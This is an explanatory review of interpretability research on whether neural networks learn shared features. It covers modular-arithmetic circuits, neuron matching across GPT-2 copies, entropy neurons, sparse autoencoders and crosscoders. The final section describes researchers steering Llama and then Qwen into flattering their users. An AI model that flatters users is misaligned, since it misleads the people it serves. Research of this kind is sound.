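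In another design, which feeds a and b in separately, the values formed a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. The researchers still count this as the same family, because the disc is a flattened torus. But the torus is just the two input circles side by side, before any addition, so sharing it is a weaker similarity than sharing a circuit.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for agreement at a higher level. They start with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. If a sum modulo 6 is odd and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 5. Each condition picks out a coset, and the answer is where the cosets overlap.

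The team expected networks to use exact cosets whenever the modulus has factors, and early results seemed to support this because networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one such frequency, alongside others that matched no exact coset, and neurons of both kinds behaved alike. The researchers therefore loosened their hypothesis, proposing that each neuron responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are neighbours when all the numbers are arranged around a circle according to the neuron's frequency. Several approximate cosets together identify the answer, even when the modulus is prime.

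This account covers networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and it correctly predicted that the number of frequencies would grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But McCracken and colleagues find agreement across networks by leaving out how the weights carry out the computation. They compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that follow the same plan with different code. Whether the networks share a mechanism depends on whether "mechanism" means the plan or the code. Olah and colleagues had asked for matching weights, which are evidence about the code.

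Networks with one hidden layer and no learned input embedding use every available frequency, but adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and ask whether these networks learn something that they and all earlier researchers have missed.

### Multiplication in the wrong order

An unsuitable list of candidate patterns can also make networks look more different than they are. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Hiroki Furuta and colleagues analysed networks trained on modular multiplication using the wave patterns that had worked for addition. They found all frequencies in equal measure instead of just a few, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition.

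*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, attributes the result to the choice of waves. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Modulo 7, the numbers 2 and 6 are the second and third powers of 3, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Multiplying them directly gives the same result, since 12 leaves remainder 5. Multiplication therefore becomes addition once the numbers are ordered by their exponents. According to the paper, with waves that follow this order, the network again uses few frequencies and its neurons fall into clean groups.

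Both sets of waves are complete, meaning that either can describe any pattern over the numbers it covers, but the description may be long or fail to match what the network does. If the 2026 analysis holds up, networks trained on addition and on multiplication share a method, and researchers missed it because they kept using the tool that had worked before.

### What carries over to large models

Stander and colleagues note that they had access to every possible input, a complete set of basic patterns, a small network, and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly. They still found the work difficult, and the circuits surprised them. Researchers who study a large language model have none of these advantages. They cannot search 156 candidates and know that they have finished, and they cannot run every input, as Wu and colleagues did to get an exact standard for comparison.

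Researchers found the alternative algorithms in ways that would be harder to repeat at scale. Stander and colleagues looked at raw activations and then checked every subgroup. Wu and colleagues tried to prove their explanation and found where it failed. Zhong and colleagues studied a network whose design ruled out the expected algorithm. Researchers can still learn from a larger model's design, as when GPT-2's allowed an induction head to work without a previous-token head. But they have to notice that the usual circuit isn't the only way to produce the behaviour.

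These cases may exaggerate the problem, because theorems relate representations to cosets, so evidence for one is often also evidence for the other. Rival explanations of a language model's behaviour may be easier to tell apart. But features of photographs and text overlap in ways that no theorem describes, like the fur and dog-body detectors that Olah and colleagues worried about. Researchers who study these features may not even know which rival explanations they need to exclude.

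Chughtai and colleagues hoped that a "periodic table" of universal features might exist for real tasks, as it does for groups. Mathematicians had worked out the table for groups long before anyone trained a network on them. Even so, within two years other researchers had changed the account of which entries the networks used and how.

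## What turns up when every neuron is compared and none is chosen in advance?

Nobody has a complete list of the features a network could learn from photographs or text, so researchers can't check candidates one by one as they did for groups. They can still search without choosing a target by showing two trained networks the same inputs, recording every neuron, and looking for pairs whose activations rise and fall together. This method also counts the neurons that have no partner, which a search for curve detectors or induction heads can't do.

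The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

ρ(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − μᵢ)(aⱼ − μⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other, μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation, and the average is over all inputs. A value of 1 means the two neurons move together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

### Matching image networks

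In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network much like AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. The copies' accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers correlated every unit in one copy with every unit in the same layer of another, then paired the units in two ways. The first method matched each unit with the unit it correlated with most, even if several units shared the same match. The second matched units one-to-one so that the total correlation was as high as possible.

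In the first layer, where researchers expect Gabor filters, the correlations ran from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Even in this layer, some filters had no close counterpart. On average, matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share core features, but that each also learns some rare ones that the others don't.

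Li and colleagues note that one network might use six units to represent human faces and another five, leaving one of the six without a partner even though both networks represent faces equally well. They also found signs that groups of units in different networks represent the same information while the individual units differ. A low correlation can therefore mean that the second network lacks the feature, or that it divides the feature differently among its units.

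In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) matched eight vision models that had much less in common. Five analyse images and three generate them, and some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone. The researchers produced 1,600 images with a generator, ran them through an analysing model, and correlated the two models' neurons across every position in every image. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the five most correlated with the other. They then looked for neurons in the generator that had such a partner in every analysing model.

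About 50 concepts typically emerged for a given set of images. For photographs of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the person's head and hand, the fish, outlines, shading and skin tone. An older method, Network Dissection, scored units against labelled regions of images, so it could find only categories that had been labelled.

The matches had no names, so in the last step the researchers displayed each one on several images and identified it by eye, which can go wrong. One neuron fired on a hat, but when the team adjusted the generator's output to raise that neuron's activation alone, the resulting images showed that it responded to the colour red. The method also requires every shared unit to have a counterpart in the generator, so it would miss a feature that helps a model tell two breeds of dog apart but doesn't help draw them. A count of 50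 concepts doesn't show what share of each model's neurons had a match.

### Five copies of GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured the share of neurons that match between models. They studied five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with only the random starting weights differing between copies, and also Pythia-160M. They chose these conditions as the most favourable to universality. If few neurons match between models with the same design and training text, even fewer should match between models that differ more.

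*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* calculated the correlation between each neuron in copy *a* of GPT-2 medium and every neuron in copies *b* to *e*, on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Each copy has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two copies involves about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons. Storing all the activations for two copies would have taken 36 petabytes, so the study kept running totals instead.

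A neuron's best match among 98,304 candidates will look respectable even if the two have nothing to do with each other. The team therefore calculated a second best match, against random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and subtracted it. The result is the excess correlation:

excess(i) = average over copies m of [ max ρ(i, neurons of m) − max ρ(i, mixtures of m) ]

As a hypothetical example, if a neuron's best partners in the four copies have an average correlation of 0.85 and its best mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.60. The mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons, but each neuron's information is spread across all the mixtures. A high excess correlation therefore shows that another copy contains a single neuron much like this one, not just the same information somewhere in the layer.

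Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and say that there is "no principled threshold". These are the shares:

| Model | Neurons | Training text | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | OpenWebText | 1,253, or 1.27% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | OpenWebText | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | The Pile | 1.26% |

(The 1.27% comes from dividing the two counts. Gurnee and colleagues give 1.23%.)

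So even in the best conditions, roughly 95 to 99 percent of neurons have no counterpart by this standard. The few that do tend to have one in every copy of the model. For the universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the correlation with the best match was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be in the same layer.

The team suggested that the share of universal neurons may fall as models grow, which would explain why it is higher in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium. But GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons, and their shares differ by a factor of three, so something other than size matters too. The two models differ in training text, how they represent position and other training settings, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

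The cut-off affects the share at least as much as the choice of model. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five copies of GPT-2 small with a smaller sample of 5 million tokens, at three points in training. They compared copies two at a time instead of averaging over four. The figures are percentages of all neurons:

| Training steps | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
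|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Lowering the cut-off by 0.1 roughly doubles the share of neurons that count as universal, and raising it by 0.1 roughly halves the share. There is no natural gap between neurons that recur and neurons that don't, so the figure of "about 5%" depends as much on the cut-off as on the network. A higher cut-off also wouldn't fully rule out pairs like Olah and colleagues' fur and dog-body detectors.

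Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and over 90% in the last two layers. They describe this as early emergence, but their first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, when most of the eventual share of universal neurons is already present. The study therefore can't show when the neurons formed.

They also tested whether universal neurons matter by setting them all to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions changed a lot, especially when the neurons were in the first layer, whereas removing non-universal neurons made little difference. But the size of the comparison group isn't clear, because the team refers to "control" neurons in one place and to all the non-universal neurons in another. If they removed all of them, GPT-2 small works almost normally without about 94%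 of its neurons, which would be a much bigger discovery than anything about universality. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that universal neurons usually have larger weights than others in their layer. Removing neurons with large weights should do more damage whether or not other networks share them, so a fair control would match the groups for weight size as well as number.

### Sorting the matches into families

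Matching identified 1,253 neurons but not what each one responds to, so Gurnee and colleagues began by calculating, for every neuron, matched or not, statistics that need no labels. Before the activation function suppresses negative values, a universal neuron's total input is usually well below zero and occasionally far above it, as it would be if the neuron responded to one specific thing. The total inputs of other neurons mostly follow a bell curve.

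They then read through many of the universal neurons by hand, and on the basis of what they saw wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example "all capitals", "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun". Some labels came from the model's vocabulary and others from spaCy, a program that tags grammar. The score for a test is the share of the neuron's variation that the label accounts for:

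1 − [ (1 − β) · var(a | no) + β · var(a | yes) ] / var(a)

β is the share of tokens with the label "yes", and var(a | yes) is the variance of the activation among those tokens. The score is 1 if the neuron has one fixed value on "yes" tokens and another on "no" tokens, and 0 if the label makes no difference to the activation.

The main families were these, with layers counted from 0:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they mostly are |
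|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or setting, such as places in Canada or medical abstracts | Not reported |

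The researchers matched neurons without choosing target features in advance, but they did choose targets, from the usual sources, when interpreting the neurons. They tested for words, letters, parts of speech and topics, and took their method for position neurons from earlier research on other language models. They note that their results replicate many earlier findings, which is reassuring about the neurons but is also what one would expect from tests built partly on earlier findings.

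While reading, the team came across a neuron that seemed to depend only on the token before the current one. When they reran the unigram tests with every label shifted by one token, they found many more. These neurons were already in the matched set, with correlations as high as the rest, but had failed the original tests because the labels were off by one token. The list of failures alone would not have revealed this. A neuron that depends only on the token two places back would fail both versions of the test.

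Semantic neurons were the hardest to classify, since no program can label every possible topic. The team used the Pile's own source categories and hand-named topics from a statistical model of the text. They say this leaves many interpretable neurons "undiscovered and uncategorized", presumably meaning neurons that a person could describe given time. Any matched neurons that nobody could describe would also be unlabelled, and the tests can't distinguish the two kinds.

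#### Eighteen letters out of twenty-six

Some unigram neurons respond most strongly to a single letter standing alone, and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Anyone who has seen such neurons for a few letters can predict one for each of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons for 18 letters, with several near-duplicates for some of them.

That makes 69% of the predicted family, compared with about 1% of neurons overall. The 1% is a share of all neurons, most of which nobody can interpret, while the 69% is a share of a list of features that somebody could write down before looking. With such a list, researchers can tell which features are missing, as they did when they noticed gaps in the ring of curve detectors. They can't do this for "semantic neurons" because nobody knows how many there should be.

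For each of the eight missing letters, GPT-2 medium may have no neuron, a neuron that falls just short of the cut-off, or a neuron that mixes the letter with something else that differs between copies. Searching the neurons below 0.5 would help distinguish these cases. It would also show whether letters are unusually widely shared or whether their sharing is just easy to notice.

#### The neurons that nobody labelled

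Gurnee and colleagues report that universal neurons "usually have clear interpretations", but they describe the family tests only for neurons above the cut-off and give no labelling rate for the other 98.7%. The statistics on skew and weight size cover all the neurons and suggest that most of the others respond less selectively, but this is indirect evidence. If the same several hundred tests had labelled non-universal neurons at, for example, a tenth of the rate, that would be strong evidence that recurring neurons tend to be interpretable. Without that comparison, universal neurons may seem interpretable partly because people have put effort into interpreting them.

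The share of universal neurons is also a poor guide to the share of universal features, because many universal neurons appear to do the same job. The team was surprised by how many did, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. If all 105 are among GPT-2 medium's 1,253 universal neurons, one feature accounts for about a twelfth of the total. Few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights. The team thinks they may respond to the same common inputs but to different rare ones. If so, some neurons matched across copies of the model may also agree only on common inputs.

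### Neurons found through their weights

In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues ranked the neurons in one copy of GPT-2 medium by weight size, without looking at what each neuron fires on. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. Most of the top-ranked neurons were unremarkable, but the fifteenth was odd. It was in the last layer, where a neuron can affect only the prediction, yet it had less effect on the relative scores of the possible next tokens than any other neuron in the model.

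The explanation is layer normalisation, a step most researchers ignore when they estimate a neuron's effect. Before a transformer turns its final list of numbers into scores, it divides the list by its standard deviation. This neuron adds a large amount to the list in a direction that barely affects any token's score directly. That raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else and all the scores move closer together. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the scores keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the model less sure, with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

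The team named these *entropy neurons*, since entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. To test the idea, they fixed the neuron at higher and higher values. Entropy rose far more than it did for 20 randomly chosen neurons, and the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron in the previous layer that lowers entropy and has output weights pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. They were cautious about the role of these neurons, because forcing a neuron to a value doesn't show how the model normally uses it, and raising the activation sometimes reduced entropy.

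*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work and looks for the same mechanism in other models. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's error, then repeated the test while holding layer normalization's divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made little difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons.

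The team also found where the entropy neurons write. GPT-2 small converts a list of 768 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens, and the team sorted the 768 directions in that list by how strongly they influence the scores. The influence drops almost to zero around the 755th. Training therefore leaves about a dozen directions with almost no influence, although one would expect the model to use all the room it has. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

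This gave Stolfo and colleagues a test that works in any model with a similar final step, without matching activations or aligning vocabularies. They measured what fraction of each last-layer neuron's output goes into the silent directions and how much of its effect passes through the division. A distinct group of neurons stood out on both measures in Meta's LLaMA2 7B, and the results were broadly consistent in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Google's Gemma 2B.

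This finding is better evidence of a shared mechanism across model families than anything activation matching had produced by then, and nobody had been looking for a neuron that controls confidence. Katz and Belinkov had noticed such neurons earlier, but guessed that they added a constant to the model's running total. A researcher who read neurons by the tokens they promote, a standard method, would have recorded this one as doing nothing.

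The follow-up was still a targeted search, since the team already knew what to look for and where, and it covered only last layers. It found neurons in the models that act on the output in the same way, but it did not show that they fire on the same inputs. In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues traced some of what triggers one of these neurons. They fed the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 again, so that it became very confident while copying. Holding the neuron at its earlier average during the repeat reduced entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. When they switched off the strongest induction head, the neuron's activation fell substantially. Nobody has shown that induction heads also drive the entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B.

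The same team also described token frequency neurons, which move a model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. For these, they first reasoned that such a mechanism would be useful when a model is uncertain, and then measured which neurons behaved that way.

Looking at weights also revealed regularities that don't depend on any one neuron having a match in another model. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a specific group of tokens, such as years, become common after about the halfway point. In the final layers, neurons that lower the probability of such a group are more common. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also found an unexplained pattern in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M: neurons that are active almost all the time tend to have output weights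 pointing nearly opposite to their input weights. These neurons have low excess correlations, so matching neurons by their activations would not identify them as recurring, even though their weight pattern clearly recurs across models.

### Do the matches survive in larger models?

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether larger models have proportionally fewer universal neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested this on models from four language families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) with up to about 30 billion parameters, and on vision models with up to 5 billion. They compared models of similar size from different families. Because these models split text into different tokens, the team aligned activations at the token boundaries both models share. Two neurons counted as a match if each was the other's best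 partner.

In both language and vision, the number of matches grew with model size according to a power law:

matches = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

From the smallest language models to the largest, the number of neurons, N, grows about fiftyfold, from 40,000 to 2 million. With α = 0.6, the number of matches grows only about tenfold, so the share of neurons with a match falls to about a fifth of what it was. That fits the earlier suspicion about size, but it doesn't fit the gap between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The shares aren't comparable with those from the GPT-2 study, because mutual best partners don't need to reach any minimum correlation. When the team scrambled the inputs to one model, only 20 to 100 matches remained, which means few of the matches are accidental.

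Dravid and colleagues also tested whether matched neurons become more selective than unmatched ones as models grow. For language models, they used a score from the GPT-2 study that measures how strongly a neuron's output concentrates on a few tokens. Matched neurons scored higher as models grew, while unmatched ones stayed near zero. For vision models, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of matched neurons that passed rose with model size, while the share of unmatched ones fell.

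So matched neurons seem more selective than unmatched ones. The vision test also covered both groups, which Gurnee and colleagues don't report doing with their family tests. But each score limits what can be found. The language score is a poor fit for anything like an entropy neuron, which works by barely affecting any token, and the vision score depends on whether another AI model recognises what the images have in common. The team calls both measures proxies and says they are best read as trends across the population.

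One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B was very specific to JavaScript. When the researchers used its activation alone to pick out JavaScript from a mixture of code in several programming languages, it scored 0.98 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than choosing at random (0.06). The comparison covers only one neuron of each kind, and the researchers chose JavaScript because the data came with labels for programming languages.

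To explain why the matched share shrinks, Dravid and colleagues start from superposition. Features are ranked from most to least important, with importance falling off as r^(−β) for the feature at rank r. The network divides a limited budget between them, so as to maximise

Σᵣ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where sᵣ is how cleanly a single neuron isolates feature r and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a muddled feature clearer is worth more than polishing one that is already clear. The best solution gives important features their own clean neurons and leaves the rest mixed together, and the number of clean neurons grows as N^(1/β). The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

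In this account, clean neurons match across networks because a single shared feature dominates each one, while mixed neurons don't match because each network mixes its leftover features differently. But the account assumes that networks trained on similar data have roughly the same features in the same order of importance. If they do, every feature could be universal even though 99% of neurons had no partner. The neurons would look just as unmatched if the leftover features differed from one network to the next. Comparing neurons can't distinguish these possibilities, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues proposed repeating their experiment with the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

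## Do sparse autoencoders avoid the problem?

If networks represent the same features but mix them into their neurons differently, comparing neurons would miss most of what the networks share. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo the mixing without naming any feature in advance. With SAEs, they have found features that neuron-by-neuron searches missed, including some that nobody would have thought to look for. But researchers still decide how finely the SAE divides up the activations, which of its features to examine and what counts as a good description of a feature, and those decisions tend to favour features that people already understand.

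### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a transformer with a single layer, whose feed-forward block has 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE rewrites the block's activations x, a list of 512 numbers, as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

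Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction in x, and b is a constant list. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most has 4,096 directions, which they call features. It calculates all the amounts in one step, much as a layer of neurons would:

f(x) = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

W and c are learned weights and constants. Training adjusts them, along with the directions, to make the following loss as small as possible over 8 billion activations:

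L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

As in sparse coding, the first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the strength of the second penalty. There are infinitely many ways to write 512 numbers using 4,096 directions, and the second penalty leads the SAE to sums that use only a few directions at a time. The reasoning is that a large collection of text covers many topics, but any one sentence touches on only a few. Some newer SAEs drop this penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest amounts, setting the rest to zero.

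The loss doesn't include any human categories, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. One feature was active mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. People reading through the neurons would probably have missed it, because when Bricken and colleagues checked each neuron's 20 strongest examples for Arabic script, they found only one in total.

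The SAE also found a distinction that is hard to imagine anyone testing for. Three of its 4,096 features responded to base64, a way of writing any computer data as a string of letters and digits. One preferred letters and another preferred digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. Then the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces, and found that it fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. They compared this with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, and remarked that many interpretability methods only look for things researchers expect. A less patient researcher might have recorded the third feature as uninterpretable, though.

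### Filling the gaps in InceptionV1

Gorton compared SAEs most directly with a targeted search, because she applied them to the same neurons that Olah's team had studied most closely. She trained them on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with strong activations because most positions, such as those showing background, produce weak ones.

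She then tested the SAE's features with the same kind of drawn curves the earlier team had used. Some closely matched the known curve detectors, and others were the additional ones that fill gaps in the ring.

Gorton also examined neuron 359 in mixed3b, one of the "double curve" detectors. The SAE split it mainly into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each of the neuron's two orientations, and the third was still a double curve detector. She suspected that the third was a mistake by the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a higher λ. As λ rose, the double curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened.

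That fits her suspicion, but it also means that the answer depends on the penalty for an active feature. At one penalty, the layer appears to contain a double curve detector, and at a higher penalty it appears to contain much less of one, though the network is the same. A researcher who already believes in single curve detectors will prefer the penalty that produces them, and may be right to, but the loss function doesn't justify that choice.

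SAEs may have been more useful for neurons that people had failed to categorise. Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise neuron 44 in the network's second layer. The SAE broke it down into detectors for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. The SAE also split a neuron that detects boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

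Gorton presents examples that she thinks reflect a general trend, but says that she doesn't "aim to defend this in a systematic way at this stage", so we don't know what share of the SAE's features were new, or what share made sense. She chose curve detectors because the existing research made them a natural subject. They were a good test of SAEs because she could compare the results with a known answer. But the gaps in the ring had already shown which curve detectors to look for. Someone might have found one without an SAE by searching for a direction, instead of a single neuron, that responds to drawn curves at a missing angle.

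Her choice of where to train also happened to suit curve detectors. InceptionV1 splits some layers into parallel branches that process patches of different sizes. To save computing power, Gorton trained the mixed3b SAE on only one branch, which earlier work had found to contain most of the curve detectors. She later trained an SAE on the whole layer and found that many features seem to be spread across branches, while curve detectors were among the most concentrated in a single branch. The features she had reported were still valid, but an SAE trained on one branch would miss some others.

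Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on five later layers, without restricting them to a branch. He found features for animals facing left or right, for animal body parts and for particular breeds of dog. He, too, gives examples instead of a full list. Both studies show that SAEs can find more features than neurons reveal, but neither examines a second network, so they don't show how many of those features recur.

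### Matching features between models

To test whether features recur, Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They trained an SAE of the same size on it and matched each feature in the first SAE with the most correlated feature in the second. The Arabic feature's best match had a correlation of 0.91. The median across all features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons directly.

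This supports the idea that comparing neurons understates how much networks share. The difference between 0.72 and 0.46 may be somewhat exaggerated, because each feature had 4,096 candidate partners and each neuron had only 512. The comparison also uses raw correlations without subtracting a chance level, which Gurnee and colleagues later did with excess correlation.

Two features can fire on the same tokens but affect the model's predictions differently. The two Arabic features had a correlation of only 0.23 when Bricken and colleagues compared how much each one raised or lowered the score of every possible next token. One pair of features responded to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, yet the correlation between their effects was negative. Both features strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next, and they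 disagreed only about thousands of other tokens that were very unlikely anyway. To give more weight to the effects that matter, the researchers calculated for each token

attribution = f(t) · v(next token)

where f(t) is the feature's activation and v is its effect on the score of the token that actually came next. Measured this way, features that fired together also tended to have similar effects. Matching neurons by their activations gives no such evidence about what the neurons do.

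Bricken and colleagues describe agreement between two copies of one design as the most minimal version of universality. For a stronger version, they compared their features with those other researchers had reported and found many similar ones, including features for German text, hexadecimal numbers, and places in Australia and Canada. This comparison can match only familiar features, those that somebody has already published, and it doesn't show how many of their 4,096 features have no counterpart.

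The base64 feature appeared so reliably that the team started using it to check whether an SAE had trained properly. Researchers similarly suspect a bug when Gabor filters are missing. Such checks catch errors, but they can also make a familiar feature look more universal than it is.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares models that differ more. Its eight pairs include Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, two generations of Google's Gemma, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. It tests the weaker claim that even if SAEs trained on different models find different features, the features are arranged in similar ways.

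First, they paired each feature in one SAE with its most correlated feature in the other. Then they calculated the distance between every two features within each model:

D(i, j) = ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖

If the feature for "king" is near the one for "queen" and far from the one for "bread" in both models, the two sets of distances will rank the pairs in a similar order. A second measure tests how well the two sets of directions line up after the best linear transformation of each. Lan and colleagues compared both scores with those of randomly paired features. They report high similarity in the middle layers of several model pairs. They also report similarities for groups of features that respond to words in a category, such as emotions.

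The random comparison shows that the pairing is informative, but not how many features have a real partner. Lan and colleagues expected some features to have no partner, so they measured similarity on a selected subset. They removed pairs whose features responded most strongly to end-of-text markers, padding, spaces, line breaks or punctuation, which they call "non-concept features". This raised the scores significantly. They also kept only pairs whose features shared at least one keyword among their five most activating tokens.

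Lan and colleagues used those filters because they remove some bad matches, but the filters also favour pairs that a person could describe with a shared word. Tokens that carry no concept can still matter to a model, as the many start-of-text neurons in GPT-2 medium suggest. Two features that agree on almost every input would also fail the test if their five strongest tokens happened to differ. High similarity in the filtered set is therefore evidence about features tied to recognisable words, but may not be evidence about other features.

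### One autoencoder for two models

A mismatch between two SAEs may come from the SAEs and not from the models, because the same SAE design can yield very different features when it starts from different random weights, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one shared autoencoder on two or more models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations into a single list of amounts:

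f(x) = max(0, W_A a_A(x) + W_B a_B(x) + c)

Here a_A and a_B are the activations of models A and B. Each feature has one amount but two directions, dᴬ and dᴮ, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the activations of both models. The loss is

L = ‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Researchers can then measure how much a feature belongs to model A by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

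R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally. A value near 1 means only model A uses it, and a value near 0 means only model B does.

Small choices in the loss affect how many features come out as shared. Lindsey and colleagues add up the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models. If each direction has length 1, the penalty is 2, the same as for two separate features, one in each model. They could instead have treated the two directions as one long vector, which would give a penalty of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. A shared feature would then have a smaller penalty than two separate ones. They recommend this alternative only when finding model-specific features doesn't matter. Even with their choice, sharing saves space, because a shared feature takes up one place in the crosscoder's list of features and two separate features take up two.

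Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features separated clearly into shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, so about 99% of the features were shared. For almost all the shared features, the directions in the two models were closely aligned. For a few thousand, the directions were weakly or negatively correlated. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

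The fine-tuned model began with the base model's weights and so inherited its features. The 99% share therefore shows that fine-tuning left most of those features in place, but not that networks develop the same features independently.

In a second, preliminary experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The models tended to share features in their early and late layers. In the middle layers, the smallest model's features differed from those of the two larger models, and the researchers suggest that new kinds of representation appear there as models grow. They did not examine which features were responsible.

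#### Models with different designs

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers first had to align the tokens. They then trained the crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat conversations.

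To test whether the shared features correspond, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter its user, which they had found without a crosscoder. They looked up the shared features closest to it in Llama, combined the same features' directions in Qwen, and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen became flattering in a very similar way. This is good evidence that features correspond across two models that different companies trained separately. The test didn't rely on the crosscoder already having a feature for flattery, since no single feature was very close to the flattery direction.

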